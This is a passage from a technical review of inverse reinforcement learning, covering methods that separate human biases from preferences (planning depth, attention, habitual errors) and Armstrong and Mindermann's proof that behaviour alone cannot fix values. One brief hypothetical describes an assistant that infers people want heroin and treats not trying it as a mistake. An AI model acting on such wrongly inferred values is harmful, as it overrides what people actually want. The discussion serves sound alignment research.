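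| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, with the mix fixed during each game | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, with the mix depending on the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The full model also behaved more like the participants when it played the games itself. In the pedestrian game, the standard model stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than the participants did, and the full model reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

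Direct imitation still predicted people's actions better in both games. The highway figures are also less impressive than they look, because drivers did nothing on 79.4% of the test steps, so a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would also score 0.794.

The new model predicted better than the standard one, but their reward functions weren't noticeably different. The two models' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly below the correlations between repeated runs of the new model, which were about 0.80 and 0.87. Both models may have found roughly the right rewards, or they may share the same errors. The comparison can't show which, because nobody knows the players' true rewards, and Kim and colleagues don't treat the learned reward as the true one. The policies were also trained with built-in bonuses for finishing and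 penalties for collisions, so the learned reward function is only part of what they were trained to maximise.

The reward function gave a higher reward to walking forward than to standing still in all ten types of road situation that the researchers compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them, so it at least did more than copy their behaviour.

It is less clear that the inferred depth measures foresight. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were perfect, all four policies would learn from the same signal on average, because the critic would correctly estimate the rewards missing from the policy's own sum. The policies differ because the critics are imperfect. Depth therefore measures how much a policy's training relied on the rewards it had collected rather than on the critic's estimates, and this is only loosely related to how far ahead a person looks.

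The researchers also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. In the pedestrian game, people whose depth varied more were less anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but the link weakened to −0.23 and was no longer significant after allowing for people's scores in the game. On the highway, more impulsive people changed depth more when they got close to another car (0.42, after allowing for scores). However, when the researchers retrained the model on the same drivers, its estimates of this change correlated only about 0.2 on average between runs. The estimates depended more on the random numbers used in training than a measure of a stable trait should.

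### Limited attention

Someone may look far enough ahead but leave things out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver notices a set of objects C with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − number of objects in C + bias(C))

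V(C) is the reward the driver can actually expect from a plan that considers only those objects. The second term is the mental effort of keeping track of them. The bias makes some types of object more or less likely to get attention. For example, a driver from a warm region might overlook ice. The modeller knows the reward function and looks for the biases that make the driver's routes most probable, taking into account every set of objects the driver might have noticed.

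In the first test, simulated drivers crossed a small grid to earn 100 points. They lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice made their car slip sideways 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the method 125 trips from each driver. It estimated biases about ice and cones accurately, but biases about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of bias, so the bias has little effect on their routes.

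The researchers also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave it the true reward function and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. It could also adjust both β and the discount factor, as well as a rate of completely random moves. Even so, the fitted model's trips were noisier than the driver's, and some never reached the goal. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the model's trips largely avoided one of them. A bias can therefore affect behaviour in ways that a simple change in rewards doesn't explain, though a more flexible reward function might have fitted better.

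A larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Most cars followed their recorded paths, while a neural network drove one car and took account of only one other vehicle per trip. Which vehicle it took into account depended on biases about the others' position, direction and whether they were getting closer. The method recovered these biases well for 215 simulated drivers, using only 12 minutes of driving from each (80 nine-second trips). This is a best case because the simulated drivers followed the model exactly. Real drivers shift their attention during a trip, and Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on people.

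To use the method, the modeller must also know the reward. Suppose that crossing some ice brings a 20% chance of hitting a cone, and that a detour loses the driver 1.5 points. If hitting a cone loses 10 points, crossing has an expected loss of 2, so anyone who notices the ice should take the detour. A driver who crosses may have overlooked the ice, or may mind cones less than the modeller thinks, since crossing makes sense if hitting a cone loses less than 7.5 points. The modeller could find out by watching the driver on a dry road where steering around a cone loses 8 points. A driver who loses 10 points for hitting a cone would steer around it, and one who loses less than 7.5 would drive through it.

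### Several biases at once

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, describe a person's planner with three numbers, which they call flexibility, optimism and adaptivity. Flexibility is the rationality level β, with one addition:

P(a) ∝ default(a) × exp(β × Q(a))

The default is what the person would do without weighing the options, such as following a clinical guideline. The higher β is, the more likely the person is to depart from the default when another action is better.

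Optimism distorts beliefs in a similar way. The person considers several models of how the world might work, and gives each a weight:

belief in model m ∝ neutral belief in m × exp(o × value expected under m)

When the optimism o is zero, the person weighs the evidence neutrally. When it is positive, they lean towards models in which things go well for them. For example, if two models are equally plausible and predict values of 1 and 3, a person with o = 1 gives the better one a probability of 88%. A negative o makes them pessimistic. Adaptivity is how readily the person makes surprising changes to their beliefs.

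The modeller chooses which quantities to fix and which to infer. Ordinary IRL fixes the planner and infers the reward. Jarrett and colleagues can instead fix the reward as a standard and ask how someone falls short of it.

They illustrate the difference with simulated doctors, who can keep testing a patient or make a diagnosis. Each test lowers a doctor's score by 1, a correct diagnosis raises it by 10 and a wrong one lowers it by 36. Half the patients have the disease, and tests are right 70% of the time, so the chance of disease is 84% after two positive results and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for a third positive result before diagnosing the disease. One biased doctor overrates how informative the tests are, and another interprets them correctly but settles for less evidence. Both diagnose the disease after two positive results.

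Ordinary IRL gives almost the same explanation for both biased doctors. It infers that the first doctor considers a wrong diagnosis 2.70 times as bad as a correct one is good, and that the second considers it 2.60 times as bad. The true figure is 3.60. Stopping early makes sense for someone who cares less about mistakes, so the method attributes the effects of both biases to the same false preference. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the doctors' preferences at their true values and inferred the biases from 1,000 simulated cases, they could tell the two doctors apart.

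Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, to study when doctors ordered brain scans. The inferred optimism was about 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for those with a gene variant that raises the risk of dementia. They note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

These results depend on the standard the researchers chose, in which a scan carries a penalty of 1 and becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition earns a reward of 2.5. If doctors cared more about certainty when treating older patients, this preference would appear in the results as a difference in their beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues describe the numbers as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a claim about what happens in a doctor's head.

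### Errors that repeat

A modeller can also account for biases without listing them. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that people's errors are consistent, so someone who walks around an obstacle on the right will probably do so again, whether from habit, bias or muscle memory. In Lerner's model, β depends on the state, so a person can make more errors in some states than in others, but they needn't repeat the same error.

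Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. The standard model, given the true rewards, still predicts route B on the fifth day because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

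J is the policy's expected total reward. The person keeps to one policy, so each action is evidence about what they will do later. The modeller uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy as the person acts.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are two routes, A and B, where B is better by 2, and β = 1. The person has a habit of taking either A on 95% of days or B on 95% of days. The B habit earns 1.8 more reward per day on average, so the model initially treats it as about six times as probable. The model gives A a probability of 18% on the first day, 73% after the person has taken A once, and 95% after they have taken it four times. The standard model gives A a probability of 12% every day.

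Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network to produce them. The network takes the current state and a set of random numbers, and each set produces a different policy. They train it so that its policies earn high rewards but differ from one another. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones.

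They tested this in three kitchen layouts, using recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup. The standard Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, although the new model had seen only the current player's actions in a game lasting less than three minutes.

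This is good evidence that the players' errors were consistent. However, Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward and left inferring unknown rewards to future work. They argue that if the standard model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward when it is unknown. This is a good reason to doubt the standard model, but it doesn't show that the new one could recover an unknown reward. The new model also assumes that people are close to optimal, and it would work less well for someone still learning the game and changing policy.

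Consistency also changes how much we can learn from the smoker's record. Under the standard model with β = 1, nine cigarettes in ten evenings make it 3,000 times as likely that smoking is better by 1 as that abstaining is. Suppose instead that the smoker has a habit of smoking on either 90% or 10% of evenings, and that J is the average reward per evening. The habit of choosing the better option more often then has an average reward 0.8 higher than the other habit. Learning that the smoker has the 90% habit therefore gives odds of exp(0.8), or 2.2 to 1, that smoking is better. The modeller still favours the wrong answer, but with far less certainty. Another thousand evenings would leave the odds at 2.2 to 1, because they would only confirm the habit. The exact odds depend on β and on how many evenings J covers.

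### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid describing the bias at all. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They could calculate how a small change to the network or the reward function would affect the policy, so they could adjust either one until the policy matched a person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because someone who tries to maximise a reward behaves exactly like someone who tries to minimise the opposite reward. More data can't fix this, as the next section explains, so they tried two further assumptions.

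One algorithm assumes that researchers know the person's reward function in some tasks. They train a neural network on 7,000 of these tasks to learn how the person plans. They then keep the network fixed and look for the reward functions that best explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.

The other algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network on 7,000 simulated tasks performed by a perfect planner, then use it to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. They then adjust the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

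Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. There were six types of planner: a perfect one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that thought the likeliest result of a move was more certain or less certain than it really was. Each type appeared with and without Boltzmann noise. The researchers planned perfectly for the inferred reward and measured the true reward they obtained, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the six types, the results were:

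| How the modeller represents the planner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational planners | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and then adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation of near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

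Learning the planner helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the algorithm with known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise. When people's choices weren't noisy, though, learning the planner was no better on average than assuming perfect planning. Shah and colleagues suggest that in these mazes a modeller mainly needs to find the best square, where even a biased person usually ends up.

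Using a neural network also had a drawback, because it only approximates planning. For people without noise, an exact calculation that ignored their biases scored 96%, well above the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning lost more accuracy than learning biases gained. Their figures support this only for people without noise, since the exact calculation did very badly with the others. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. The later methods of Kim and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues take this approach, using neural networks for planning but specifying the limitation to look for.

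The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. When the researchers skipped the initial training on perfect planners and adjusted the network and the rewards together from the start, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour well, although the reward was almost useless.

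### Has a bias become a preference?

The methods differ greatly in what they assume and how much data they use:

| Method | Main assumptions | Data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Known reward; listed attention biases | 12 minutes of driving per simulated person | Attention biases |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Three types of bias; a chosen standard for the reward | 1,000 simulated cases | Size of each bias |
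| Kim and colleagues | One reward function; a short list of planning depths | Roughly 90 to 110 games per person | Reward and planning depth |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Known reward; consistent, near-optimal behaviour | Under three minutes of play | The person's policy |
| Shah and colleagues, known rewards | Same planner in every task | 7,000 tasks with known rewards, 1,000 without | Planner, then reward |
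| Shah and colleagues, near-optimal start | Same near-optimal planner in every task | 8,000 tasks, plus 7,000 simulated ones | Planner and reward together |

A model can misclassify a bias as a preference, as ordinary IRL did with the two doctors. It can also make the opposite error, as the dementia study would have if doctors cared more about certainty for older patients. Predictive accuracy doesn't reliably reveal either error. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the version that predicted best inferred rewards that were almost useless.

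The most direct check is to apply the method to a case where the modeller already knows the reward, withhold that reward from the method, and compare the inferred reward with the true one. If the inferred reward is wrong in the same direction each time, as with the doctors who seemed not to mind mistakes, it probably reflects a bias as well as what people want.

An experimenter can also change the reward and the conditions for planning separately. If pedestrians in the crossing game earn extra points for finishing early, the inferred reward for speed should rise by about that amount, while the inferred planning depth should stay roughly the same. If they instead have to remember a list of numbers as they play, the depth should fall and the reward should stay the same. A large change in the wrong quantity suggests that the model isn't separating the two properly. The test isn't perfect, because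 people may plan more carefully when there is more to gain. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their depth measure in a related way, by putting the same person under time pressure.

A relatively easy check is to refit the model from different starting points. If two runs find combinations of planner and reward that predict behaviour equally well but imply different preferences, the data don't show which is right. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are correct, since all the runs could be wrong in the same way. Testing whether the method recovers the known biases of simulated people is also useful, but success only shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

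It is hard to find a task with a known reward that would reveal how the smoker plans when deciding whether to smoke. A game played for points wouldn't produce a craving, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Starting from the assumption that the smoker plans near-optimally doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can then most easily explain nine cigarettes in ten evenings by giving smoking a high reward.

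## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

Every method in the last section needed something besides behaviour: tasks with a known reward, a list of possible biases, or an assumption that people plan well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that modellers always need such help, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The modeller needs a normative assumption about which choices count as mistakes, and behaviour alone cannot supply it.

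### One choice and three explanations

Suppose a woman picks tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. She may like tea better and choose well, hate tea and always choose whatever is worse for her, or not care and say "tea" by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function p that takes any reward function R and returns the policy the person would follow if they had that reward function. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the modeller knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing the person for longer would add no information.

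A planner has to specify what the woman would do under every reward function she might have had, and not only under her real one:

| Planner | If she likes tea better | If she likes coffee better | If she likes both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better drink, or tea in a tie | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Picks the worse drink, or tea in a tie | Coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Says "tea" by reflex | Tea | Tea | Tea |

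She has only one reward function, so her behaviour shows one cell of the table but not the rest of its row. With two drinks and three possible reward functions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners, and four of them choose tea under each reward function. A modeller who thinks all eight equally likely therefore gives tea a probability of one half under every reward function, so seeing her choose tea doesn't change the modeller's beliefs about her tastes.

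For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the reflex planner, which returns π for every reward function.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the modeller knows exactly how someone chooses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the behaviour of a correctly modelled expert determines the reward up to a "potential". A potential adds reward when the person enters a state, such as being in the kitchen, and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when they leave, so it changes no decision. Rawat and Rust count such identification problems among the basic challenges shared by economics and machine learning. Watching the expert in sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity over the potential, but it would not reveal a tea-hater who always chooses the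 worst option, because they would do so in every environment.

### What the ambiguity can cost

An assistant might not need to know the right reward function if it could do reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of a policy π when the true reward function is R, then for any policy π that the assistant might follow,

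max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (largest regret of any policy under any R)

Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function under which it occurs, so that the best and worst policies under R differ by M. Suppose the assistant's policy falls short of the best by x, which puts it M − x above the worst. Under −R, which reverses the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the assistant falls short of it by M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M / 2. By the theorem above, the person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the assistant can't tell which is the true reward function.

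In the drinks example, let each drink be worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant serves a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An assistant that always serves tea risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin each time limits the expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee less.

The bound describes the worst case, not a likely one. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The result is also easy to prove because it allows absurd planners. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, saw little new in this part of the paper and recommended more emphasis on the claim about simplicity.

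### Opposite rewards without absurd planners

The same behaviour can fit opposite rewards even when we assume that people plan in ordinary ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Calling makes sense if she wants money and trusts the odds. It makes just as much sense if she wants to charm him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call therefore fits two reward functions that, within this hand, are exact negatives of each other.

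Watching the card player in other hands would help separate her biases from her preferences, especially a hand in which she already knew her opponent's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judging her by those hands already requires many normative assumptions. Examining the mental procedure she uses to make decisions might also help, provided the modeller knew what each part of it represented.

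Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an even simpler case. A machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then it presses a different button. Someone who had read the machine's whole program could still liken the switch to coercive brain surgery, to release from tiresome social obligations, or to a change in what the machine enjoys. Similarly, a craving might override what the smoker wants, free the smoker from other people's expectations, or, for an hour, change what the smoker wants.

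### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists routinely face many explanations that fit the same data. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, and people choose the simplest, following Occam's razor. A modeller could likewise give simpler planner-reward pairs a higher prior probability and hope that the absurd ones end up improbable.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

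| Planner | Reward function | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Indifferent, acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Loves tea, chooses well |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Hates tea, chooses worst |

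In the middle row, the smoker wants to smoke on exactly the evenings when they smoke and to abstain on all the others, so they never make a mistake.

These pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Take any compatible pair, including the sensible one that a thoughtful observer would give. A short extra program can run its planner on its reward function and so produce π. Another short program can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero. If the two conversions together add at most c to the length, then

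K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

Negating both parts of the sensible pair (p, R) gives another pair, (−p, −R), that also fits the behaviour. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is the same. The complexity of the two pairs differs by at most c. If the sensible pair describes a smoker who wants to quit but gives in to cravings, the negated pair describes a smoker who wants the opposite of everything the first one wants, but fails to pursue it and so acts the same way. Program length therefore can't be used to tell whether R or −R describes what the person wants.

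This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 means the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if it can express the conversions briefly, so that c is small. The conversions use operations such as applying a planner to a reward function, finding the action with the highest reward and reversing a sign, all of which are short in ordinary languages. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem, but the language with the special 0 doesn't solve the original one, because its inventor would have had to decide which pair was sensible before designing it.

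Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the reflex planner close to the minimum, because it takes about as long to run as π itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours a reward of zero, and limiting only that of the planner favours the one that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex still allows an explanation in which the person acts by reflex on some days and gets exactly what they want on others.

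### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the sensible one. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a sensible pair has to describe people's mistakes in great detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in them the person is always perfectly right or always perfectly wrong. Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* condenses this to the claim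 that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

Another argument is that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between people. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for the other side. Which combination of preferences and biases seems sensible therefore depends on the observer's background as well as the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

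These arguments are suggestive but leave a gap, because a sensible pair can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to produce it. For example, the law of gravity and the planets' starting positions are far shorter than a record of the planets' movements, but contain more information because they also imply what would have happened if a planet had been heavier. If people have wants and habitual errors, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both. But it would not necessarily have labels showing which parts were wants.

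The size of c matters too. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves the probability, so a pair that is 100 bits longer is about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior might therefore strongly favour it over degenerate pairs that are nearly as simple. A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier version asked for an upper limit on c and called the assumption about complexity strong, but later found the authors' explanation of that assumption convincing.

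The sign-flipped pair is the harder problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any small difference in length between the two reflects the conventions of the language, not what the person wants.

The same ambiguity exists in physics, but it is harmless there. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but an engineer can use either and get the same answer. Two explanations of a person can also predict identical behaviour forever, but an assistant will do very different things depending on which one it acts on. In an example from a comment under the post, an assistant decides that people want heroin, since those who try it go on wanting it, and that most people's failure to try it is a mistake.

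### Why unlimited data and computing power are not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem, because neither data nor computing is a constraint, and says it is still wide open.

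He starts with what the inferred reward is for. If an assistant only has to do a task as well as an expert, an accurate model of the expert is enough. To do better, it has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to drop, and a more accurate model of that behaviour doesn't identify them. An assistant that followed a perfect model of the smoker would smoke on nine evenings in ten, and one that followed a perfect model of a chess player would lose the queen whenever the player would.

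Modellers normally improve a model by checking its predictions, but they cannot use predictions to check whether it has correctly separated good decisions from bad ones. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also expects little from asking what the brain is built to optimise, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want from an assistant.

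He accepts that the method works for narrow tasks such as driving from A to B, where a simple model of error is approximately right, but he thinks it probably can't work for designing a city or running a company. This fits the results in earlier sections, where the methods that succeeded with real people mostly involved games or journeys with an obvious goal.

Armstrong makes the same distinction between predicting and helping in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating something as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. An assistant attributes preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, and an attribution that predicts behaviour well may serve that purpose badly.

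### Good predictions from the wrong values

In practice, modellers have neither a complete table of behaviour nor unlimited computing power. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecification, describe how prediction misleads them. Models are trained to predict observed actions, but nobody observes the values and beliefs behind those actions, so nothing directly corrects a mistake about those values and beliefs.

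People's choices can misrepresent what they want because they lack information, as with the woman and the two shops, or because they forget things. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to want to reset them. If a model includes an option that a person doesn't actually have, their failure to take it can be misread as dislike. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, labelling this in software as a deliberate act assumes that it reveals the pilot's values.

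Long-term plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could score 100%, but if it gets the timing of two days wrong, it scores 98%, which is lower than the model with the wrong values. The error in those values shows only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

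Like Evans and colleagues, Steinhardt and Evans simulated procrastination and found that a model without hyperbolic discounting assigned a high probability to the person hardly caring about the task. When the person finished it on the last possible day, the estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting point, because the model now attributed all her behaviour to noise.

The available data often make it hard to see how a person's plans unfold. Internet companies have records of very many people, but the records are short. Even when a company follows one person for years, it sees only what they do online. It might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or job they were studying for.

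Longer records of behaviour, and better records of what people knew, would solve some of these problems but not all. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts what he would do in a wide range of imagined situations. They conclude that standard IRL would fail to identify his true values even with data from infinitely many such situations.

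### What shared or weak assumptions can do

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as support for their argument, though it looks like a counterexample. The theorem applies to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. A friend who says that the smoker "really" wants to quit is using such assumptions.

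That makes the problem more practical, because a machine could borrow these assumptions. Armstrong suggests that it might be enough to point an AI system that already understands human concepts to a collection of psychology research and tell it that the research is roughly true. In a comment he adds that he expects this to come much closer to the right assumptions than other approaches, but not to get them exactly right. The language model that Horter and colleagues used to spot biased answers worked in a similar way, and it failed on the biases that it couldn't recognise.

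Examples can also supply the assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour fits many planner-reward pairs. Like Shah and colleagues, it uses cases where the reward is known to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. Someone still has to specify the rewards in those cases.

We can infer a good deal about preferences even from weak assumptions. If we assume that the tea drinker isn't indifferent and that she more often picks the drink she prefers, then her choosing tea more often means she prefers it. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes assuming only that people learn. If a small child is offered a cupcake and a cricket fifty times and ends up reliably eating the cupcake, the child probably prefers it, however odd the early choices were. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* formalises this idea. However, as in the canteen example, such an assumption may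 identify a person's favourite option without showing how much they value the others.

Even a weak assumption, such as that people eventually learn what is best for them, can be false. It would lead an observer to conclude that smoking is best for smokers.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A modeller can also avoid choosing a single reward function, and instead report all those that remain possible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of people who all make mistakes. For each person k, the modeller declares a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best policy, and keeps every reward function r for which

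(return of the best policy under r) − (return of person k's policy under r) ≤ εₖ

The modeller then keeps only the reward functions that satisfy this for everyone. The method needs no theory of why people err, but it does need the limits. A simplified version of the smoker's case shows how much depends on them. Let g be how much better smoking is than abstaining, somewhere between −1 and 1. Smoking on 90% of evenings loses 0.1 × g an evening on average if g is positive, and 0.9 × |g| if it is negative:

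| Declared limit on the average loss | Values of g that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.45 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 |

If abstaining is really better by 1, only the last row includes the true value, and that row rules nothing out. Acting cautiously doesn't solve this. With a limit of 0.45, supplying cigarettes loses at most 0.5 an evening and withholding them loses up to 1, so an assistant that minimises the worst-case loss supplies them. It would do the same for any limit between 0 and 0.9.

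The method does much better when people make different mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards. They also proved that a varied enough group can narrow the set to those under which the ideal behaviour is best, even if nobody in the group is close to ideal. In one test, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one. The researchers measured how far the ideal route fell short of the best route under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the group grew from 1 person to 20. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever most people do as desirable.

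They found the same with a small language model that learned from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred reward ranked a correct answer above a slightly faulty one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

These demonstrators shared a goal and erred in different places, so together they covered everything, which a thousand smokers who all give in to the same temptation would not do. The problem of the indifferent tea drinker also arises here, because a reward function that values everything equally fits any behaviour. To exclude it, the researchers pick the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, which assumes that the demonstrators are better. The limits may also be unknown in practice, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues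 suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

### Predicting someone in a new situation

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants and that it chooses perfectly is limited in predicting what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much such an observer can say about the agent's choices in a new environment, with AI systems in mind. They assumed that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer can't see the agent's model of causes, which determines what the agent expects when something changes.

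In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models fit everything observed so far. In one, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

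The system's past behaviour still narrows the range of advantage it could see in A over B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. A range entirely above zero would rule out B. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range further, while allowing it to make small errors widens it. If the observer and the system know only that the environment has changed, but not how, past behaviour rules out no decision.

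Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, however much of it we observe. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes its decision would have turned out equally well for the same person if they had belonged to a different group. If the decision succeeds 70% of the time for one group, the agent's behaviour is consistent with believing that changing the person's group would have altered the success rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points.

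These results also assume that the observer can see the outcome the agent cares about. If the agent pursues something that only correlates with the outcome the observer sees, the ranges widen. In the medical example, if the agent counts as successes at least 90% of the recoveries the observer sees, the lower limit for A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the observed outcome, the agent's behaviour no longer narrows the range.

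## Using other evidence to decide which choices were mistakes

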